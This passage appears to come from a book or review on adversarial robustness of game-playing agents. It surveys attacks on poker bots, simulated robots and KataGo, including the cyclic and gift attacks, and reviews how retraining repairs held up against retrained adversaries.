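Match results are a poor guide to exploitability. *DeepStack* (2017), which presents a program for no-limit poker, reports no discernible relationship between the two even in limit hold'em, where exploitability can be computed exactly. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition but lost more to Lisý and Bowling's attacker. This doesn't prove that Act1 is less exploitable, because these losses are lower bounds on each program's exploitability and a better attacker could reverse the order.

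### Learned best responses, from small games to Go

Local best response relies on a rule of thumb about poker hands. Timbers and colleagues replaced this rule with a neural network that learns from experience, so that the method works in other games. Their attacker looks ahead with a tree search, which chooses moves in the usual way on the attacker's turns and takes them from the victim's policy on the victim's turns. If the game has hidden information, the search samples the victim's cards from the exact probabilities implied by the victim's earlier actions.

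They first tested the attacker in games small enough to compute exploitability exactly. Against rough approximations of equilibrium play, it found between 94.9% and 99.9% of the true exploitability.

Results in larger games were less reassuring. Against a reconstruction of Slumbot, the learned attacker won 1,259 per hand. Local best response had won less than that when it could act freely in every round, but it won 4,020, more than three times as much, when Lisý and Bowling restricted it to the last two rounds. The comparison is rough because the two attackers didn't face exactly the same program. Still, it suggests that an attacker that comes close to the exact answer in small games can miss most of a weakness in a large one.

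Timbers and colleagues trained two Go-playing victims using the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for Go, chess and shogi. The victims learned to evaluate positions in different ways, but both used 800 simulations per move, which are roughly equivalent to visits in KataGo. The adversary won about 20% of its games against one victim and 40% against the other. Both rates are below the 50% that a copy of the victim would score.

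The researchers then changed only the order of training. The adversary trained first against AlphaZero with one simulation per move, then with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. Wang and colleagues read the published chart as showing that this adversary won 90% of its games against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 simulations. A 65% win rate is an average payoff of 0.3, so changing the order turned a worthless bound on exploitability into a substantial one against the same kind of victim.

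A gradual start probably helps because an untrained adversary loses almost every game to a strong opponent, so its reward barely distinguishes better moves from worse ones. The adversary can settle into a style of play that no small change improves, even though a very different style would win. Tseng and colleagues also saw adversaries stop improving in Go.

Training the attacker too little can mislead in the same way. Timbers and colleagues trained their attacker against two players of Leduc poker, a very small version of poker. One player always folds, and the other is a partly trained approximation of equilibrium play. Their exact exploitabilities are almost equal, at 1 and 1.01, but the attacker took longer to learn to exploit the second. If training had stopped early, the second player would have looked more robust. Researchers who report a failed attack should therefore say how much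 they trained the attacker.

### One exploit can hide another

When Wang and colleagues first attacked KataGo, their adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Two passes in a row end a game of Go, and the adversary tricked KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind on points. When KataGo searched with 8 visits per move, the adversary won only 15% of the games, but it won 88% if it used a slower search that modelled KataGo's own search exactly.

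Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and trained a new adversary. It found the *cyclic attack*, which leads KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones that it wrongly evaluates as safe. This attack also beats KataGo without the passing rule, and it works against far deeper search. KataGo therefore had this second weakness all along, but the first adversary did not expose it.

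Once the first adversary won 99.9% of its games, a second exploit could add at most 0.1 percentage points to its win rate, so training barely rewarded finding one. Even an exact best response may not reveal every weakness, because one reliable way of winning is enough to maximise the score.

This also suggests that an adversary fitted to one frozen victim will provide only a narrow range of practice. Against a frozen victim, the adversary faces a one-player problem, which always has an optimal strategy that never randomises, so it can maximise its reward without varying its play. It learns one way to win and steers every game towards the positions where that works. A victim that trains against it sees those positions repeatedly, and few others that might expose a weakness.

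Suppose a victim has three separate weaknesses, and the best attacks on them win 99%, 97% and 95% of games. If an adversary finds the first and training removes it completely, the victim's win rate against that adversary might rise from 1% to nearly 100%, but the best response would still win 97% of games, down from 99%. A victim needs to train against many different winning attacks to become robust, even though one is enough to show that it is weak.

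The argument doesn't show how much the victim learns from each line of play. The cyclic attack also beats other strong Go programs without further training, and Wang and colleagues report that human experts can learn to use it. The adversary's play may be narrow, but it exposed an error that several programs share. If a victim corrected the general error instead of learning one reply, training against a narrow adversary could still work well. Experiments would have to test whether victims do this.

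### Searching for failures without training an attacker

Another way to find varied weaknesses is to search directly for positions that the victim plays badly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) does this with MADRID, a method tested on TiZero, an agent trained to play a football video game.

MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells and groups starting positions by the cell the ball is in. It compares TiZero with several reference policies, which are other ways of playing the game. For each cell and reference policy, it stores the starting position with the highest *regret* found so far, which is how much better the reference policy does from that position than TiZero does. In every round, MADRID slightly changes a stored position, measures the regret again, and stores the new position if its regret is higher than the current entry's.

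An adversary can drop every exploit except its best one, but MADRID must keep a separate entry for each part of the pitch, so it collects different failures, including one that involves offside. A developer could use such a collection as starting positions for training, without first training an attacker.

MADRID can't detect a weakness that all its reference policies share with the victim. High regret in a position it constructs shows that the victim would play badly there, but not that an opponent could steer a normal match into that position. A trained adversary has to reach the critical position from the start of the game, so each of its wins demonstrates a complete attack.

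### Attack settings that suit one victim

Researchers who train an attacker must choose settings such as how fast it learns and how much it explores. Reusing settings that worked on another victim can make the new victim look safer than it is.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, tested this with simulated robots. Their attackers slightly alter the victim's sensor readings, rather than playing a game against it, so that it chooses worse movements. In the type of attack used for this comparison, the attacker picks an action for the victim to take and then computes a small disturbance that pushes the victim towards that action.

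They trained six victims, each with a different defence, and attacked each one with the same 432 combinations of settings. For each defence, they listed the strongest 5% of attackers, about 22 combinations, and compared the lists. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of combinations on both divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 22 that shared five combinations would score 5/39, or about 0.13. The overlaps were low, so the most damaging settings against one defence were rarely among the most damaging against another.

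The measured weakness also depends on the type of attack. One victim, which had trained in alternation with an attacker, scored about 5,781 on a walking task when it was not under attack. The most damaging of 600 attackers of one type reduced this to 4,701, a loss of less than a fifth. The most damaging of 432 attackers of another type reduced it to 1,624. These scores varied widely between runs, but a test with only the first type would have made the victim look far more robust.

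Andam and colleagues also warn against averaging over attackers. In one comparison of five agents, an agent that some attacks had driven almost to zero ranked above another that never failed so badly, by both mean and median. A real attacker would choose the strongest attack available, so the worst result matters more than the average. They recommend reporting the worst result, or the average over the strongest few percent of attackers.

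The results may not carry over exactly to opponents in games. But those opponents also learn by reinforcement learning and depend on similar settings, so the same problem is likely. Repairing a victim in effect gives it a new defence, and the settings that worked before the repair may no longer be the best.

Proper tuning takes a lot of computation. The full evaluation used 2,328 attackers per agent, and testing all six defences took about 8,292 processor-hours for each simulated robot. A smaller search may often be enough. In a smaller test, 56 randomly chosen combinations of settings came close to the strongest attack from the full search, though they never beat it.

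### How many test games are enough

Even a well-trained adversary can appear harmless if it plays too few test games. For example, an adversary that wins one game in 20 on average against a repaired victim would still win none of 50 independent games about 8% of the time.

A 95% confidence interval shows which win rates are compatible with the result. By the usual convention, its upper end is the win rate $p$ at which so poor a result would have a probability of only 2.5%. The chance of losing all 50 games is $(1-p)^{50}$, so

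$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.025, \qquad p = 1 - 0.025^{1/50} \approx 0.071.$$

Zero wins in 50 games is therefore compatible with a true win rate of about 7%. Even a rate that low would be worrying if the adversary loses to amateurs. The adversary would have to lose about 370 games in a row to bring the upper end down to 1%, and 1,000 games without a win would bring it down to about 0.4%.

These figures assume that the games are independent. If both programs play almost the same moves every time, 50 games may contain little more information than one. The interval also covers only this adversary's win rate. Even if this adversary lost a million games in a row, another might still win every game.

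Small samples can also exaggerate a weakness. Suppose 100 adversaries each have a true win rate of 5%, and each plays 50 test games. The chance that at least one of them wins seven or more games, an observed rate of at least 14%, is about 70%. A researcher who reports only the best result will overstate the weakness, and the figure may no longer be a lower bound. Choosing the best adversary first and then measuring it on new games avoids this problem.

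### When the test overstates the danger

The main concern so far has been that the attack misses weaknesses. It may also find more than a real opponent could, because the attacker gets unlimited practice against a copy that never adapts.

Local best response even queries the victim's program for how it would play every hand it might hold, which is information a human opponent doesn't get. In Go, Timbers and colleagues' attacker uses the victim's network during its search and learns from roughly 200 million training examples. Nobody could collect that many by playing a few games a day on a server they don't control. An unusual series of losses might also alert the operator, and a victim that kept learning might change before the attacker had finished training.

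Timbers and colleagues accept part of this objection. They suggest that if attackers have only limited access to a program, developers may reasonably care more about how it performs against ordinary opponents. For example, a bank that runs a trading agent on its own servers may face less risk than the exploitability of a frozen copy implies.

Limiting access to a victim protects it less if attackers can practise on another program. The cyclic attack was trained against KataGo, but it also beat programs that the adversary had never played, and people can use it without running any software during the game. An attacker who can't copy the victim may therefore be able to practise on a similar, freely available program. The operator wouldn't see that practice and might have no warning before the victim lost its first real game against the attacker.

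## Experiments with simulated robots

Gleave and colleagues ran the first test of the repair in 2019, on simulated robots that compete in four games:

- *Kick and Defend* is a penalty shootout between two humanoid robots. The victim is the kicker.
- In *You Shall Not Pass*, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The victim is the runner.
- In *Sumo Humans*, two humanoids fight in a round arena, and a robot wins if it is still standing after the other has fallen.
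- *Sumo Ants* is the same contest between four-legged robots.

OpenAI researchers had already trained and published the victims. The victims learned in pairs, each against randomly chosen old versions of its opponent, for 680 to 1,360 million timesteps. A timestep is one moment of simulated time, in which each robot observes its surroundings and moves its joints. A robot observes the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, and the position of its opponent's joints.

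Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries against each victim, from different random starting points, and kept the best. The adversaries trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as many as the victims, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. They got a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

### Winning without standing up

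In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for the normal opponent, a blocker trained by self-play alongside the runner. The adversary never stands up but lies contorted on the ground, and the runner falls over without being touched.

The adversary in Kick and Defend doesn't stand up either. In Sumo Humans, a robot that falls loses at once, so the adversary kneels in the centre of the arena instead. One victim fell over in 88% of its games while trying to tackle the kneeling adversary. The adversaries trained against the other two victims won 62% and 45% of their games, less often than the best normal opponents did.

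The attack worked poorly in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues suspected that the adversary had too little influence over what the victim observes, because an ant's joint positions amount to only 15 numbers, compared with 24 for a humanoid. The result fits this explanation, but the two games also differ in other ways. For example, a four-legged robot is harder to knock over, whatever it observes.

### The masked victim

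The runner lost because of what it observed, and the adversary lying on the ground hardly obstructed it. Gleave and colleagues showed this by *masking* the runner. They replaced its observation of the opponent's position with a fixed value, typical of the start of a game, and left the rest of the runner unchanged. The masked runner won 99% of its games against the same adversary.

Masking does not work as a general defence, because the normal blocker won 78% of its games against the masked runner, compared with 47% against the unmasked one. Which runner is better depends on the opponent, even though it seems that players could be ranked by how well they run past someone.

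Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange opponent would confuse these victims, using one opponent that moved at random and another that didn't move its joints. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games. In Kick and Defend they won between 30% and 50%, so some of the adversary's wins there may have little to do with the attack.

The researchers also recorded the activity inside the victims' networks. They fitted a statistical model to the activity during games against a normal opponent, then used it to estimate how probable the activity in other games was. Activity was least probable against the adversary, but only slightly more probable against the randomly moving opponent. The random opponent almost never won in three of the four games, so unfamiliar observations alone aren't enough to make a victim fall over, and the adversary had found particular ones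 that do.

Self-play had not prepared the victims for the adversary's strategy. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim and its normal opponent may have reached a local equilibrium. The adversary starts from random parameters, so it can end up with a strategy far from anything the normal opponent would try.

### The repair and the second attack

Gleave and colleagues then repaired the runner in You Shall Not Pass by *fine-tuning* it, which means continuing to train a finished network. One version of the runner trained only against the frozen adversary. The other faced either the adversary or the normal blocker, chosen at random at the start of each game. In *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, Gleave (2020) adds that this second version played half of its games against each opponent and trained for 20 million timesteps, the same number as the adversary.

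Both versions learned to counter the adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But the runner that trained only against the adversary could no longer play well against the normal blocker. The researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*, a common problem when a neural network trains on a new task without practising the old one.

Training against a mixture of opponents limited the runner's decline against the normal blocker but didn't prevent it. The normal blocker won 57% of its games against this runner, up from 48% against the original. Each figure comes from 1,000 games, so the nine-point gap is about four standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance. However, these results cover only one repaired runner, and another training run might have produced a runner that did better or worse.

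The repaired runner got worse against an opponent it met in half its training games, so a lack of practice doesn't obviously explain the decline. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner relied on features of its observations that help against a normal blocker but are easy for an adversary to manipulate. A runner that learns to ignore these features becomes less vulnerable to attack but loses some of its skill. The classifiers that Balcan and colleagues studied face the same trade-off, because their non-robust features are informative until someone attacks them.

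Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on each repaired runner. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first adversary had won against the original runner. They also lay on the ground, but won by tripping the runner, whereas the first adversary had never touched it.

### Did the weakness survive?

This result could mean that the repair failed, since the attacker wins as often as before, or that it removed one kind of weakness, the tendency to fall over at the sight of a strange pose, and forced the attacker to find another. Gleave and colleagues conclude that adversarial policies are hard to eliminate, but also that the repair seems to protect against attacks that rely on confusion. Gleave calls the repaired victims "meaningfully more robust", but allows that they may have undiscovered failures.

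The win rates support the pessimistic reading. An adversary's score is a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, and this bound didn't fall. The new adversaries also beat the original runner, which had never been repaired. So the runner could probably be tripped all along, and the first adversary didn't need to learn to trip it because it already won 86% of its games by confusing it. KataGo's passing mistake hid the cyclic attack in much the same way.

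The change in tactics is evidence for the optimistic reading. If a confusing pose still worked as well as before, we might expect at least one of the new adversaries to use it. But an adversary learns whatever its training finds first, so a confusing pose may still exist even though both adversaries learned to trip the runner instead. A more direct test would be to penalise the adversary for touching the runner and see whether it could still win. It would also help to mask the adversary from the repaired runner's observations. If the runner still tripped, contact alone would explain the falls.

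An adversary that trips the runner is closer to playing the game properly, since a blocker is supposed to stop the runner physically. But the new adversary does this while lying on the ground, and a person would step over it or go around. I would not call a runner robust if it can't do the same.

The optimistic reading of what the runner learned is therefore plausible, but it doesn't show that the runner became harder to beat. The evidence is also thin, since it comes from one victim in one game after one round of retraining. Later rounds might have worked better, and Gleave and colleagues themselves proposed training against a growing population of opponents.

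### Practice against stronger attacks

If a victim learns to resist only the attacks it trains against, training against a stronger adversary might remove more of its weaknesses. Several groups developed stronger attacks on the same robots, and two of them used these attacks to retrain the victims.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a method for explaining a network's decisions to guide the adversary's training. Their main results were that the attack exploited victims more effectively and varied less between training runs. These results don't show how a repaired victim fares against a retrained adversary.

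In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained the adversary to maximise the difference between its own reward and the victim's. In a zero-sum game this is equivalent to maximising its own reward, but many games also give intermediate rewards that don't sum to zero. Guo, Wu and colleagues retrained one set of victims against their own adversaries and another set against adversaries from Gleave and colleagues' method, then tested each set against the other set's adversaries.

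The swap shows how much a repair against one adversary helps against another. In You Shall Not Pass, the original runner won 26% of its games against the stronger adversary, and 86% after a repair against the weaker one. In the video game StarCraft II, the same kind of repair barely helped against the stronger adversary. The repaired victim avoided defeat in 87% of games against the adversary it had trained with, but in only 4% against the stronger one, up from 2% before the repair. The repair seems to have removed a weakness in You Shall Not Pass, but only defended against a single attack in StarCraft II.

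Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, gave the adversary a second network that learns to imitate the victim. The adversary receives this network's prediction of the victim's next action and can plan around it. In Kick and Defend, their adversary won 89% of its games against the original victim, compared with 48% for Gleave and colleagues' method and 80% for Guo and colleagues' method.

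They then repaired victims with each method, mixing in games against the normal opponent. The table gives the percentage of games each victim won against Bui and colleagues' adversary.

| Game | Original victim | Repaired with Gleave and colleagues' attack | Repaired with Guo and colleagues' attack | Repaired with Bui and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 10 | 31 | 52 | 91 |
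| You Shall Not Pass | 33 | 46 | 58 | 88 |
| Sumo Humans | 14 | 32 | 46 | 41 |
| Sumo Ants | 20 | 17 | 19 | 20 |

Training against the older attacks helped in the first three games, but in Kick and Defend and You Shall Not Pass it helped much less than training against the adversary used in the test. Results in Sumo Ants barely changed because most of its games end in a draw.

Every adversary in Guo and colleagues' swaps and in this table had learned to beat the original victim, and none was retrained after the repair. Even the 91% therefore shows only that the repair worked against the earlier attacks. Gleave and colleagues' repaired runner also won about 90% of its games against the old adversary, but then lost to a new one.

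Victims retrained against Bui and colleagues' attack also did better against the normal opponent in three of the four games. In Kick and Defend, for example, their win rate rose from 71% to 87%. This seems to contradict the forgetting that Gleave and colleagues found, but the victims had also trained against the normal opponent, so they may have learned to beat it in particular. A fairer test of general skill would use normal opponents they hadn't trained against.

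### How much a small repair can change

Bui and colleagues also proved a result about adversaries that train against a changing victim, and it has a consequence for repairs. Let $A(\pi)$ be the highest discounted score that any adversary can get against a victim with policy $\pi$, counting the adversary's reward minus the victim's. Suppose a repair changes the policy from $\pi_0$ to $\pi_1$, and that in every state the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is at most $\varepsilon$. Then

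$$A(\pi_0) - A(\pi_1) \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\sqrt{2\ln 2}\;\max|\Delta r|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two players' rewards in one timestep. A repair that barely changes the victim's behaviour in any state therefore can't make it much less exploitable.

In practice, the bound is too loose to show whether a given repair was big enough. Gleave and colleagues used a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$. If a win gives 1 and a loss −1, the factor in front of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is about 23,000. The bound then rules out an improvement of 0.1 only if $\varepsilon$ is below about $2\times10^{-11}$, a negligible change in behaviour.

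### Adversaries that stand on the sidelines

Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moved the attack to settings with more than two parties. Their adversaries are neutral agents, such as a third group of soldiers on a StarCraft II battlefield or other cars on a simulated motorway. These agents take no direct part in the victims' task but can affect it by where they go. In a battle between two teams of eight soldiers, neutral adversaries cut the victims' win rate from 95% to 8%. On the motorway, they cut it from 100% to 12%.

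In a different StarCraft II battle, Peng and colleagues froze three adversaries and retrained the victims in their presence. The victims' win rate rose from 0% to 80% under attack but fell from 95% to 35% without one. The retraining did not stabilize, so these figures may depend on when it stopped. The drop in win rate without an attack resembles the forgetting that Gleave and colleagues saw in the runner that trained only against its adversary, and including ordinary battles in the retraining might have reduced it.

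Peng and colleagues also tested a defence from *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which comes with a proof for two-player games. In a battle with one soldier on each side and a neutral adversary, a victim won 4% of its games under attack without the defence and 82% with it. When Peng and colleagues retrained the attackers, the defended victim's win rate fell to 38%.

The drop is described as a collapse, but 38% is still far better than 4%. The second attack also used a different number of adversaries, so the drop doesn't come from retraining alone. The defence's proof doesn't cover battles with a third party. Extra agents can get in the victim's way however well it plays, and nobody knows how often a perfect victim would win these battles.

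## Attacks on the Go program KataGo and the repairs in its public training

The simulated robots were clumsy compared with people, so their falls might only show that weak agents are easy to exploit. KataGo is a much stronger agent. Wang and colleagues attacked a network from June 2022. They estimate that it plays like a weak professional without search, and better than any human when it searches with about 128 or more visits per move. KataGo's creator, David Wu, responded by changing how the program trains, and researchers then attacked the repaired networks. Such repeated attack and repair is rare for a program that people use every day.

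### How the adversary trains

In victim-play, the adversary learns only from its own moves in games against a frozen KataGo. It also searches differently from KataGo.

KataGo's search builds a tree of possible continuations and adds about one position per visit. To choose which position to add, it walks down the tree from the current position. From a position $x$, it moves to the next position $c$ with the highest score

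$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimated value of the positions already examined from $c$ onwards, and $\hat\pi(c)$ is the probability that the network assigns to the move leading to $c$. $S$ is the number of positions examined from a given point onwards, so the second term favours promising moves that the search has explored little. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strong this preference is. On the opponent's turns, KataGo uses the same network and searches for the reply that is worst for itself.

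The adversary's search uses this formula only on its own turns. On the victim's turns, it draws a move at random from the probabilities that KataGo's network gives. Suppose the adversary threatens a large group that KataGo could save with one obvious move. An ordinary search would choose that move for KataGo, so it would give the threat little value. If KataGo's network nearly always plays elsewhere, the adversary's search gives the threat a high value.

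Sampling from the network predicts how KataGo would play without search. Wang and colleagues also built a slower version that runs KataGo's own search at each of the victim's turns, but this multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. If the adversary used 600 visits and the victim 4,096, one move would take about 2.5 million visits. They used sampling for most of their results.

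The adversary starts with random parameters and a small network, which needs about a fiftieth of the computation KataGo's network needs to evaluate a position. At first it loses almost every game. To help it learn from these losses, Wang and colleagues kept a feature of KataGo's own training in which the network also predicts details such as who will control each point at the end of the game. They also used a *curriculum*, a series of increasingly strong victims, similar to the gradual start that helped Timbers and colleagues.

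KataGo's developers publish networks from its whole training history, which made the curriculum of opponents easy to build. The main adversary first trained against a very early network that played without search, and moved to the next network whenever it won more than half its games. After ten earlier networks, it faced the strongest one. The researchers then increased that network's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move.

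### The passing trick and the first patch

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 361 points, and each tries to control more of the board. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last of them.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary trained for only 20.4 GPU-days and almost always beat KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into passing too early. The adversary takes one corner of the board and leaves some stones scattered through KataGo's much larger area. A human would consider these stones dead, because KataGo could capture them at any time. Under the rules used in these games, however, the area around them does not count as KataGo's until KataGo captures them or makes the area completely secure. When KataGo passes before doing so, the adversary also passes,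 which ends the game, and wins on points.

In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted a win by about 135 points on average, but KataGo was one pass away from losing by about 86 points.

This was a real mistake in the game KataGo was playing, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, KataGo had trained under these rules, received them as an input, and had its options for human-style play switched off. Human players would agree to remove the dead stones before counting, so the mistake might not matter much to someone who uses KataGo to study human games.

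The first patch, the rule against early passing, involved no training. It lets KataGo pass only when it has no legal moves left outside its own completely secure territory. Against the patched version, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. The patch hardly changed KataGo's general strength; the patched version won 46% of its games against the original.

But the rule also created a new weakness. In some standoffs, whichever player moves first loses stones, so the right choice is to pass. The patched KataGo can't pass, so it has to give up its stones. Wang and colleagues discovered this when they trained an adversary that started from an early KataGo network. The adversary learned to set up such standoffs and beat the patched version, but it lost to the unpatched one.

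Another adversary, trained from random parameters, found the cyclic attack, which exploits a weakness in both versions that the passing trick had hidden. The adversary won all 1,048 of its games against the patched KataGo without search and 95.7% at 4,096 visits. It also won 97.3% of games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, so its success didn't depend on the patch.

Training this adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues estimated at 14% of the compute used to train KataGo's network. Tseng and colleagues later estimated that KataGo's training used more compute, which lowers the figure to 10%. Much of the adversary's compute went to running a victim that searched deeply. The adversary played about a million games, less than 2% of the number in KataGo's training.

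### The cyclic attack

The attack has three stages:

1. The adversary places a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it, and KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
2. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from the outside.
3. It fills the ring's remaining liberties and captures the whole ring. This swings the score so heavily that KataGo can't recover.

KataGo could usually prevent this by connecting the ring to another group or capturing some of the stones around it, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late.

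A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team analysed one such game. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo estimated its own winning chance at over 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary began to build a square of four apparently dead stones, and from move 74 it slowly surrounded KataGo's ring around them. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might find. After that the ring was lost, though the game went on for another 109 moves.

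In most of its losses, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

Searching more deeply helps KataGo, but it still loses most of its games to the adversary. At a million visits per move, the adversary won 82% of 50 games against the unpatched version. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the adversary won 72% of 50 games, though with so few games the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. The researchers also took five positions from games KataGo had lost at a million visits, just before the decisive mistake, and let it search each one with a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

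The adversary learned a different attack before the cyclic one. After 220 million training steps, it was beating KataGo without search by leaving many stones open to capture around a large group that was short of liberties. This failed almost completely when KataGo used 4,096 visits of search. By 270 million steps, the adversary was mostly using the cyclic attack, but it struggled against deeper search until nearly 500 million. By then it had learned to set traps that close several moves before the capture, which are harder for a search to find.

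During one training run, the adversary exploited several of KataGo's mistakes in turn, moving to a new one in response to stronger victims in the curriculum. If the researchers had stopped the run at 220 million steps, they could have concluded that a moderate amount of search makes KataGo safe.

### Why KataGo misjudges rings

Go programmers already knew that programs had trouble with ring-shaped groups, but such groups are rare in normal play and nobody knew that an opponent could produce them reliably. Wu suspects that the network computes a group's safety by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, this information could travel back to where it started, so the network might count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe.

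Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring shape itself matters. In one position from a real game, they opened the ring by changing the colour of one stone. This changed the score by at most one point and did not affect the safety of any group or the best next moves. Yet many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions very differently.

The difference between the two positions was clearest in a few groups of neurons at layer 26. The same groups later changed in networks that had trained on cyclic positions. This suggests that the repair changed how KataGo evaluates rings in general and didn't just teach it replies to particular positions. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers compared few positions and didn't test whether altering these neurons directly improved KataGo's play.

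### People and other programs

Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player and a member of both research teams, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the Go server KGS, a version of KataGo set up by someone outside the team. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat almost anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, another open-source program, with each searching 100,000 visits per move.

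The adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained against. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, although even the best humans almost never beat either. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it kept mispredicting these programs' moves. A person who understands the attack can adjust it when the opponent replies differently, and other players have since used it against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

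The researchers let the public play the adversary on KGS, where it played over 2,300 games and received a rank of about 17 kyu, roughly novice level.

Pelrine's success shows that the attack uses a simple idea that works in many positions. A beginner can learn from a short explanation to defend against it by counting the liberties of a ring and rescuing it in time. A lasting repair would have to teach KataGo to do this too.

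### Training on cyclic positions

Volunteers train KataGo by running self-play games on their own computers and uploading the results. In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of these games from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. He chose positions from Wang and colleagues' games and spent several hours adding contrasting examples, such as the same group with more or fewer liberties. These should discourage the network from learning a crude rule such as "every ring is in danger". Wu wrote at the time, "we'll see if that tiny rate has any effect".

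KataGo plays both sides of these games, so it never faces a frozen adversary. Ordinary self-play rarely exposes the mistake, because neither side tries to create a ring. If the game starts with a ring that is nearly surrounded, the capture may be only a few moves away, and one side can find it by chance or by search. The result then gives training data that contradicts the network's evaluation.

The original adversary's win rate fell steadily. It had won all 50 games against the last network before the change, even at 200 visits. Against a network from May 2023, it won 118 of 2,000 games without search, none of 50 at 32 visits, and none of 400 at 1,600 visits. The last result is strong evidence that its true win rate at 1,600 visits was below 1%.

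Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the repaired networks for another 1,155 GPU-days. The adversary recovered, winning 188 of 400 games (47%) against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits it won 7 of 40. It still captured rings, but in the game the researchers published, the ring had moved from a corner of the board to the middle of one side.

The adversary's win rate against the original network at 4,096 visits also fell, from 97% to 56%, so the new version of the attack was more specialized to the repaired network. If the repair had only blocked a few familiar positions, we might have expected the new attack to work at least as well against the original network, which had never learned to defend.

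The repair also increased the compute needed for the attack. Against the original network, an adversary that started from random parameters won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits after about 750 GPU-days and 94% after about 1,200. Against the repaired network, an adversary that already knew the cyclic attack needed nearly 1,200 additional GPU-days to reach 47%, though two crashes wasted some of that compute. The win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped for a conference deadline, and they roughly estimated that reaching 90% would take 10,000 GPU-days. They thought exploiting KataGo might take an impractical amount of compute if it received much more adversarial training.

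### The networks of December 2023 and May 2024

As KataGo's training continued, online players kept finding new kinds of cyclic positions. Wu added these to the training too, which raised the share of games that began from such special positions to a few tenths of a percent. By December 2023 the original adversary no longer won any games. Tseng and colleagues then trained two new adversaries against that month's strongest network.

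They started the first from an early version of Wang and colleagues' adversary that had not yet learned to use rings. It learned to exploit a different weakness, in what the researchers call the *gift attack*. KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two of its stones. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but here the rules forbid it because it would recreate an earlier board position. KataGo loses its two stones for nothing, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

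The mistake is odd because KataGo's network receives the list of moves that this rule forbids as input. Even without the rule, the exchange would not have helped KataGo. The gift adversary won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits, well above the number at which the network is superhuman, but it worked less well as KataGo searched more deeply.

Tseng and colleagues trained the second adversary starting from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network. This *continuous adversary* again used rings. It won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Tseng's institute, FAR.AI, concludes in *Beyond the Board* that attacks on this network are harder to carry out but its defences are still incomplete.

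The two adversaries attacked the same network but found different weaknesses, probably because their training started from different points. If the researchers had continued training only the cyclic adversary, they might have thought that rings were the only serious problem left.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then attacked a stronger network from May 2024. They again started from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network, and it learned to capture larger, more elongated rings. This *big adversary* won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Pelrine also reproduced attacks on the repaired networks by hand.

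The table compares the attacks. New training is the adversary's total compute minus the cost of the adversary it started from.

| KataGo network | Adversary | New training (GPU-days) | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at other search depths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | original cyclic | 2,223 | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | fine-tuned cyclic | 1,155 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
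| December 2023 | gift | 1,701 | – | 91% at 512 |
| December 2023 | continuous | 1,098 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | big | 293 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

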